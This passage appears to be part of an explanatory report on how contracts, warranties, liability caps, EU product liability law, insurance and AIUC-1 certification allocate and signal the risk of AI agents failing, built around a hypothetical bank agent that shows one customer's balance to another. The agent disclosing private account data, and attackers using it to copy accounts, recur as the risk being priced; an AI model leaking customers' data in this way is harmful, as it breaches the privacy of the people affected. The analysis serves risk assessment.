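| Liability cap | The vendor never pays more than a stated total | At most the last 12 months' fees |

A contract usually contains several of these terms, and the liability cap can greatly reduce what the buyer could collect under most of the others. If the bank pays $200,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, fixed damages of $1 million are worth at most $200,000 unless the contract exempts them from the cap. A service credit of 10% on one monthly bill would be worth less than $1,700, and some contracts make credits the buyer's only remedy.

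### What the large developers promise

Many vendors build their agents on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Under the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it is mostly the customer who pays when a model misbehaves.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, add product-specific rules to a general services agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks contract changes, the current agreement dates from January 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on June 17, 2025. Google Cloud revised its service-specific terms for generative AI and agents several times in 2026.

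| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | No promise that the service will meet the customer's requirements | "As is", with no promise that outputs are accurate or error-free | May be inaccurate or offensive, and not designed to meet the customer's legal obligations |
| Agents | Customer is responsible for what OpenAI's agentic features do and share on its behalf | No separate rule; customer must judge whether outputs suit its use | Customer is "solely responsible" for agents' actions |
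| Copyright claims over outputs | Covered, with exclusions | Covered, with exclusions | Covered, with exclusions |

None of the three contracts promises that a model will refrain from any particular behavior. In the section headed "Warranties", Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement went slightly further and warranted that the services would materially conform to their documentation. That promise helps the bank only if the documentation describes the behavior the bank is worried about.

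Liability caps then limit what a customer can recover for anything else that goes wrong. Anthropic caps its liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost business. According to ConductAtlas's summary, OpenAI's current agreement has the same limits. Google Cloud's general terms also cap liability.

The customer may have to pay the developer. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's terms, customers had to indemnify the company against claims related to their applications. If Mr Smith had sued OpenAI over something the bank's agent told his neighbor, the bank could have had to pay OpenAI's lawyers. Anthropic's terms require customers to defend the company against claims related to data they provided, which could well include Mr Smith's account record.

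Both companies promise to keep a customer's content confidential, and the bank might argue that a disclosure breaks this promise. The argument looks weak if the developer sent the reply only to the bank's software, which then showed it to the wrong person. Even if the argument succeeded, Anthropic's cap would apply.

### Why copyright gets better treatment

The indemnities for copyright are much more generous. Anthropic and OpenAI exempt theirs from the liability cap, and Google's covers claims about its training data as well as its outputs. Microsoft announced its Customer Copyright Commitment in September 2023. Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers* reports that by the end of that year Anthropic had joined Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others in offering such protection. Microsoft's commitment also covers copyright and gives a buyer no assurance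 about an agent's conduct.

The developers probably treat copyright differently because they can control more of that risk. They choose the training data and build the filters, and a court decides whether anyone infringed. They exclude the cases they can't control. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer turned off OpenAI's safety features or combined the output with another company's product. Google excludes outputs that the customer should have known were likely to infringe. By contrast, whether an agent discloses data depends heavily on choices that only the bank makes, such as which database account the agent uses. Google Cloud also states that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", so the indemnity for outputs doesn't cover them.

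These are standard terms, and a large buyer can negotiate better ones. The bank's vendor can also promise the bank more than the model developer promised the vendor, but the vendor then has to cover the difference. If the vendor pays the developer $60,000 a year and has to pay the bank $1 million, it can recover at most $60,000 from the developer under a 12-month cap.

### What a promise to pay reveals

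Economists have long treated warranties as signals of quality. Michael Spence studied markets in which buyers misjudge how often products fail in his 1977 paper *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability*. A guarantee can inform these buyers because it costs the seller less on a reliable product than on an unreliable one.

Suppose two vendors would each earn $50,000 on the bank's contract before any payouts. One has a 1% chance of a disclosure in the year and the other has a 20% chance. A promise to pay $1 million if a disclosure occurs would cost the first vendor $10,000 on average and the second $200,000. Only the first can profitably make that promise, so the bank can tell the vendors apart by whether they offer it, without testing either agent.

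With a cap of $200,000, the average costs fall to $2,000 and $40,000. Both vendors now make money by signing, so the promise no longer distinguishes them.

Sanford Grossman took the argument further in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). If everyone can see afterwards whether a product failed, the seller of the best product will offer a full warranty. Buyers will then infer that any seller offering less has a worse product, so the next-best seller has to match the offer, and so on down. A seller that offers no warranty therefore reveals that its product is the worst.

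Grossman's assumptions don't hold for the terms above, so it would be a mistake to use his argument to assume the worst about all three developers. Most disclosures are hard to detect, and the customer's own settings can cause one. A developer also can't predict what millions of customers will build. In a 1981 study of consumer warranties, George Priest argued that their terms mostly assign each loss to whichever side can prevent or insure against it more cheaply. His explanation fits the developers' terms better than Grossman's. A missing warranty is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe, though it does mean the bank bears the loss.

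### What $1 million rules out

The same reasoning gives the bank a number. Let $G$ be what the vendor earns on the contract before payouts, $L$ the payment per disclosure, and $m$ the number of disclosures the vendor expects in a year. Signing is profitable only if

$$mL < G, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < \frac{G}{L}$$

With $G$ at $50,000 and $L$ at $1 million, $m$ must be below 0.05, so the vendor must think the yearly chance of a disclosure is below about 5%. The bank's limit is 1%, and the vendor would have to promise about $5 million per disclosure to indicate that it thinks the chance is below that limit.

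The promise shows only that the vendor expects at most 0.05 disclosures a year, or one in 200 million conversations. The 300,000 clean tests are evidence about the agent itself, and they show that the actual rate could still be as high as 100 a year. If the vendor's belief rests on those same tests, the promise adds no new evidence. An overconfident vendor will also sign readily, so when the bank asks five vendors for a promise, the one that offers the most may be the most optimistic rather than the safest.

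Ordinary contract terms weaken the signal much further. In the table below, the vendor cares only about average profit, disclosures are independent, and the bank pays $200,000 a year.

| Terms of the promise | Disclosures a year at which the vendor breaks even | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for every disclosure | 0.05 | 5% |
| Same, with $100,000 added to the price | 0.15 | 14% |
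| Same as the first row, with payouts capped at a year's fees | 0.29 | 25% |
| Same as the first row, from a vendor with only $100,000 to pay with | 0.69 | 50% |
| Same as the first row, but the bank can prove only one disclosure in 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Capped at a year's fees, and one in 50 provable | 14 | Almost 100% |

In the last row, a vendor that expects 14 disclosures a year can still sign a "$1 million guarantee" without expecting to lose money. The difficulty of proving a disclosure weakens the guarantee as evidence more than any other factor, and it is easy to overlook because the contract doesn't mention it.

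Exclusions, by contrast, remove whole kinds of disclosure from the calculation. If the promise excludes deliberate attacks, a vendor can sign it even if it is certain that attackers will succeed. An exclusion for "misuse" can have the same effect if the contract doesn't define the word.

A vendor is also least likely to be able to pay when the bank most needs the money, because one fault can affect every customer that uses the same agent. If 100 banks hold the same promise and each has one disclosure, the vendor owes $100 million. If it has only $10 million, it can pay each bank a tenth of what it promised. The bank should find out how many such promises the vendor has made and whether it has insurance or reserves to cover them.

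The bank can correct for a higher price by asking for two quotes, one with the promise and one without. If $1 million of cover adds $20,000, the vendor probably expects fewer than about 0.02 disclosures a year. If it adds $300,000, either the vendor thinks a disclosure is fairly likely or it is charging heavily for its own uncertainty. The estimate is rough, because a vendor that badly wants a well-known bank as a customer may underprice the cover.

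A promise can also change the vendor's conduct after the sale. A vendor that will owe $1 million per disclosure has a reason to test each update, but also a reason not to look for disclosures that have already happened. The bank should therefore put someone else in charge of finding them.

### US law on promises and disclaimers

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, governs sales of goods. A seller creates an *express warranty* by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty". "The agent never shows one customer's data to another" could qualify, but "our agent is the safest on the market" would probably count as sales talk.

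If a seller makes an express warranty in one clause of a contract and disclaims it in another, the Code gives the disclaimer no effect where the two can't reasonably be reconciled. But a written contract often includes a clause stating that it is the whole agreement, which can prevent the bank from relying on anything the vendor's salespeople said or emailed beforehand. The bank can therefore safely rely on a promise that a behavior will never occur only if the promise is in the signed contract.

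The Code also implies warranties that the contract doesn't state, chiefly that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Sellers can exclude these with conspicuous wording or with phrases such as "as is", which is why disclaimers in software contracts are often in capital letters. Sellers can also limit the remedy, but a court may set the limit aside if it leaves the buyer with no real remedy. Anthropic addresses this in its terms by stating that the cap applies even if a remedy fails "of its essential purpose", but a court would still decide what effect to give those words.

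It is unclear whether any of this applies to a hosted agent. Article 2 covers movable goods, and many courts have treated software sold as a copy as goods. The bank never receives a copy of a hosted agent, and courts have often treated such agreements as contracts for services. The rules on services differ by state and generally don't imply the same warranties. A detailed written promise matters more for a hosted agent because the bank may have little else to rely on.

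US courts enforce fixed damages if the amount is reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm, but not if it is a penalty. A promise to pay fixed damages is a strong signal only if the amount is large, yet a court might consider $1 million excessive for revealing one account balance. The bank should therefore record how it arrived at the figure, including the cost of investigating, notifying customers and dealing with regulators.

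### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, some liability exists whatever the contract says. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

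Only natural persons can claim for their own injury or loss, so the bank can't use the directive to recover its costs from the vendor. The damage must be death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data that people use only for professional purposes aren't covered.

Mr Smith would probably have no claim under the directive either. Showing his balance to a neighbor doesn't destroy or corrupt his data, and a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. He might have a claim if the disclosure caused a recognized psychological illness. Otherwise he would more naturally claim under EU data-protection law, and that claim could well be against the bank. The directive prevents companies from using contracts to avoid liability to injured people, but the bank and the vendor can still agree which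 of them finally pays.

### A clause the bank could use

A useful clause makes it easy to establish whether a breach has happened and hard to avoid paying. Using the schedules from the bank's earlier draft claim, it might read:

> 1. From 1 January to 31 December 2027, the agent will not make a disclosure (Schedule B) in any conversation with a customer, including conversations in which someone deliberately tries to cause one.
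> 2. The promise covers version 4.1 and every update the vendor installs. It does not cover a disclosure that happened because the bank signed in the wrong customer or gave the agent access beyond Schedule A. The vendor must prove that one of these exceptions applies.
> 3. An assessor chosen by the bank will run an agreed grader on every conversation and review everything it flags and all complaints. The assessor's written finding decides whether a disclosure happened.
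> 4. The vendor will pay the bank $1 million for each disclosure within 30 days of the finding, up to $5 million for the year. No other limit on liability in this contract applies to these payments.
> 5. The vendor will keep $5 million available for these payments, in a separate account or through insurance that the bank has approved.
> 6. The vendor has given the bank the result of every test the vendor knows of in which version 4.1 made a disclosure. If this is untrue, the bank may end the contract and recover all its fees.

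Item 3 affects the arithmetic most. If the grader and the assessor together catch 90% of disclosures, each disclosure costs the vendor $900,000 on average, and the break-even chance of a disclosure is about 5.4% a year. If the bank waited for complaints instead, and only one disclosure in 50 produced a complaint, the break-even chance would be 92%.

A vendor can verify the promise in item 6 by checking its own test records, whereas it can't be certain that its agent will never leak. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010) proposed a similar rule, under which a paid supplier could not disclaim responsibility for serious hidden defects that it knew about. The principles aren't law, so the bank needs item 6 in its contract.

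The vendor will probably ask for changes, and the bank can learn from them. If the vendor accepts everything except the words about deliberate attacks, the bank should examine the red-team results more closely. If the vendor wants the ordinary cap restored in item 4, it is offering the 25% promise in the table, regardless of the figure left in the clause. If the vendor refuses item 6, the bank should ask which results are missing before discussing the price.

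## Insurance

Item 5 of the draft clause lets the vendor keep its $5 million available through insurance. The bank could also insure itself against losses that the vendor doesn't cover. In both cases an insurer must decide whether to accept the risk and how much to charge. Vendors sometimes present an insurer's acceptance as evidence that the agent is safe.

### Pricing without a claims history

A car insurer can count past accidents, but few companies have yet made insurance claims over AI agents. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, proposes that insurers start as they did with cyber insurance, by combining several kinds of indirect evidence:

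- What the agent does and what it has permission to do. The bank's agent reads account records but can't move money.
- The controls around it, such as restricted database access, human approval and logs.
- Scenarios in which it could cause a loss.
- The cost of similar losses under older kinds of insurance, such as cyber cover.
- The suppliers it shares with other customers, especially the model's developer.

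Insurers can also test the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares this to penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a company's computers.

Suppose the bank asks for $5 million of cover, and the insurer settles on three scenarios:

| Scenario | Expected events a year | Average payout | Expected payout a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent discloses one customer's data in ordinary use | 0.01 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
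| The agent gives bad advice, and customers claim | 0.05 | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| An attacker uses the agent to copy thousands of accounts | 0.002 | $5 million | $10,000 |

Write $m_k$ for the expected number of events of kind $k$, $L_k$ for the average payout, and $e$ for the share of the premium that goes to expenses, profit and a margin for error. Then

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\sum_k m_k L_k}{1-e}$$

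The expected payouts add up to $30,000. If $e$ is 40%, the premium is $50,000.

The insurer can protect itself in case these guesses are wrong. The $5 million limit caps what it pays in a year, a deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the bank, and exclusions remove whole scenarios from the cover. A deductible also gives the bank a reason to keep supervising the agent, which it might otherwise do less carefully once insured.

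The insurer can then pass on part of the risk through *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. Under a quota share, the reinsurer receives a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of claims. With an 80% quota share, the bank's insurer would pay only $1 million of a $5 million claim. Under excess-of-loss reinsurance, the reinsurer pays only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. Zhu expects insurers to rely first on quota shares and on protection against high total losses in a year.

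### From a premium to a probability

The bank sees the $50,000 premium and the $5 million limit, but not the insurer's table. It might guess that 60% of the premium goes to claims and that any claim would use the whole limit. The expected number of claims would then be

$$m = \frac{0.6 \times 50{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000} = 0.006$$

At 10 million conversations a year, 0.006 claims a year is 0.6 per billion conversations, which appears to meet the bank's target. But the insurer in this example expects 0.062 claims a year, or 6.2 per billion conversations, about ten times as many, because most claims would cost far less than the limit.

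Even the full table wouldn't determine the disclosure rate. The insurer reached $5,000 for ordinary disclosures by multiplying 0.01 events by $500,000. Another insurer might expect 0.1 events at $50,000 each and quote the same premium, although it would be assuming a rate of one in 100 million rather than one in a billion. Without a history of such claims, neither insurer can show that its cost figure is right.

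Later claims would be of limited help in telling the two rates apart. An insurer that covered 100 such banks would expect one disclosure a year at the lower rate and ten at the higher, so it could soon tell which rate was right if it heard about every disclosure. But if only one disclosure in 50 led to a claim, a year without claims would be likely at either rate, with a chance of 98% at the lower and 82% at the higher.

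Comparing vendors' premiums is more useful. If an insurer quotes $50,000 to cover one agent and $150,000 to cover another on identical terms, it probably considers the second riskier. The bank still can't turn either premium into a failure rate.

### What triggers a payment

Insurers sell several kinds of *affirmative cover*, which is insurance that explicitly covers AI failures. The insurer Mosaic offers aiSure, a performance product supported by the reinsurer Munich Re. Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, sells liability cover backed by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and combines its cover with policies from the insurer Chaucer in a package called Vanguard AI. Zhu describes the triggers for these products. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs bought a policy in February 2026. The available description of it comes from TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy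 with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with the chief executive of the company that arranged the policy.

| Cover | Trigger | Would it pay if the agent told a neighbor Mr Smith's balance? |
|---|---|---|
| aiSure | A measured score misses an agreed threshold | Only if disclosures count toward the score |
| Armilla | An AI error or underperformance causes damage, with no break-in required | Possibly, if the wording treats a disclosure as an error |
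| Vanguard AI | A cyber incident, a technology failure or AI behavior, with agreed rules for dividing a mixed loss | Possibly, under one of the three parts |
| ElevenLabs' policy | Financial loss from false statements by the agent, or from leaked data | Probably, if the leak caused a financial loss |

Performance cover works best for things that can be measured often. A bank could use it for a fraud detector that has to catch 95% of a set of known frauds. It is a poor fit for disclosures, because an agent that had to handle 99.9% of conversations correctly could mishandle 10,000 a year without triggering a payment, and some of those could be disclosures. Zhu uses the term *basis risk* for the general problem that a buyer can suffer a loss when the measure shows nothing wrong.

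Armilla's full policy wording is not readily available to the public, according to Zhu, so the bank should read the policy before relying on a one-line description of the trigger. The bank could also describe to the insurer a specific disclosure and ask it to confirm in writing that the policy would pay.

### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. The July 15, 2026 edition has 51 active requirements. AIUC reproduced that edition in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

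Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The standard requires outside testing of the agent's resistance to attack, and outside testing for harmful or out-of-scope replies, false statements, unsafe tool calls and customer-defined risks.

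A certificate lasts 12 months, but the vendor must have the tests repeated at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In early 2026 it merged the rule on approving system changes into the one on accountability, and the rule on transparency reports into the one on transparency policy. The July edition keeps both mergers. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says the January revision also clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. A bank should check which edition a vendor passed.

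The suggested controls for requirement A005, "Prevent cross-customer data exposure," include telling customers when the vendor combines their data with a competitor's, and separately encrypting the data of each tenant (an organization using a shared service). A vendor could keep two banks' data apart in this way and still let its agent show Mr Smith's balance to another customer of the same bank. The requirements on limiting data access and preventing leaks of personal data are closer to what the bank needs. The bank could also ask the vendor to list disclosures between account holders among the customer-defined risks, so that outside testers look for them every quarter.

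None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. When ElevenLabs (2026) announced its policy on February 11, it called itself the first company to go live with insurance based on AIUC-1. Its voice agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if AIUC divided them evenly. ElevenLabs didn't publish the number of failures. Even if all 417 tests in a category had passed and had resembled ordinary use, the same results for the bank's agent would not rule out about 72,000 disclosures a year.

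ElevenLabs also didn't announce the policy's limit, insurers or exclusions. It says agents that customers build on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, so a customer's agent still needs an assessment. AIUC similarly told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a bank has configured a particular use properly.

### Exclusions, and policies that don't mention AI

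Most US businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims for injury and property damage. Many insurers use standard wording written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO introduced a form that lets insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Advertising injury matters to the bank because the standard definition includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy. The form is optional, so two companies with the same basic policy may have different cover.

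Some insurers have drafted their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI from directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. AIG and Great American also filed AI exclusions with US regulators in 2025, although AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusion. A filing doesn't show that a particular customer's policy contains the exclusion, so the bank has to check the endorsements attached to its policy.

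By late 2026, exclusions were becoming more common, and other companies were selling cover for the excluded losses. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized businesses that covers AI agent losses outside standard cyber and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

Many policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, a situation insurers call *silent cover*. AIUC's study, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. AIUC profits when companies buy explicit cover, so the figure calls for some caution. The broker Willis found that professional liability insurers moved from silent cover to explicitly covering or excluding AI between January 2025 and January 2026. Both findings can be true, because Willis looked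 at only one kind of insurance.

Suppose the bank has a silent cyber policy and its agent discloses Mr Smith's balance to a neighbor. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee accessing data without permission. Here nobody broke in, and the agent may have had permission to read the record. The bank would have a stronger claim if its policy also covered privacy failures, as a Travelers form described by Zhu does. If the agent had exceeded its permissions, the insurer and the bank might dispute whether software can be the "attacker" that the policy requires. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording.

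The bank's insurer could also argue that the vendor's professional liability policy should pay because the agent was faulty, and the vendor's insurer could reply that the bank gave the agent too much access. Vanguard AI's agreed rules for dividing a loss address such disputes only among the policies in the package.

### Whether insurance is evidence of safety

An insurer has a stronger reason than the vendor to find faults before the sale, because it may have to pay for those it misses. METR and other assessors that don't insure the agent have no such stake. An insurer can also refuse cover or demand controls. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in 2026, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, featuring AIUC co-founder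 Rajiv Dattani, makes the same case for certification, arguing that the tester has "skin in the game" if insurance depends on the tests.

A certifier has more to lose from a bad certificate if it pays part of the claims. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy. Suppose a certifier earned a yearly commission of $10,000 on the bank's premium and paid none of the claims. It might lose future business over a bad certificate, but it would not lose $5 million. If it had to pay a tenth of each claim, it would owe $500,000 on a claim for the full $5 million limit, which is 50 years of commission. The bank should ask AIUC, or any other certifier that also arranges insurance, what share of a claim it would pay.

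AIUC also writes the standard, tests agents against it and issues the certificates. According to Schellman, an accredited auditor, AIUC's team starts by working with the vendor to find gaps in its evidence and safeguards. This may well make agents safer, but AIUC then helps judge a system it helped prepare. The outside auditors provide some check, although they need AIUC's accreditation to do the work. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

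Like a vendor that offers a warranty, an insurer can profit from an unsafe agent if it charges enough. An insurer that charges a $2 million annual premium for $5 million of cover, and has 60% of the premium available for claims, could afford a full-limit loss about once every four years. Insurance is therefore almost no evidence unless its price and limit are stated. Because of the limit, the insurer also pays no more for a leak of 5 million accounts than for a smaller leak that already costs $5 million.

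The insurer's conditions may be more useful to the bank than the insurer's willingness to sell a policy. If the insurer requires a separate database session for each customer, the bank can check that the vendor has built this control, which reduces the risk whatever the premium. The bank should also ask which exclusions the insurer added after examining this agent. An insurer may put a general AI exclusion in every policy because it lacks data, but if it excludes data leaks only after testing the agent, it probably found something that worried it.

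### One fault and many claims

Insurers can usually rely on their customers not all having losses at once. Customers whose agents are built on the same model may all have losses together, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model developers.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks for $5 million each, and each bank has a 1% chance each year of claiming the full amount. The insurer will pay an average of $5 million a year. If the claims are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that they will total at most $25 million in a given year. If one shared fault causes all of them, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $500 million. A premium based only on the average would be the same in both cases, but the insurer would need far more in reserve for the second.

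A shared fault also makes the insurer's record look like stronger evidence than it is. After ten years, these policies would add up to 1,000 years of cover. If losses were independent, the chance of no claims would be about 0.004%, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the annual risk was below 1%. With the shared fault, the chance would be 90%. The insurer could truthfully advertise 1,000 policy-years without a claim, but it would have learned only as much as it would from insuring one bank for ten years.

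Zhu recommends that insurers limit their total exposure to each shared provider. This makes an insurer more likely to survive a widespread failure, but a buyer should check whether its policy shares a limit with other customers' policies. Tests can also share a weakness, and AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li considers it settled that owners are responsible for what their agents do, but not how insurers should price the risk. Pricing is difficult, he says, because agents leave thin records of what they did and may not behave the same way twice. Zhu advises insurers to manage their uncertainty carefully instead of seeking statistical precision, and to record AI claims separately so that they can later base prices on data.

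*Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability. The paper, whose contributors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, still considers AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on incident data, catastrophe models and standards. For extreme losses, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, it suggests that developers might have to insure one another through a jointly owned company, or investors or governments might have to take on part of the risk.
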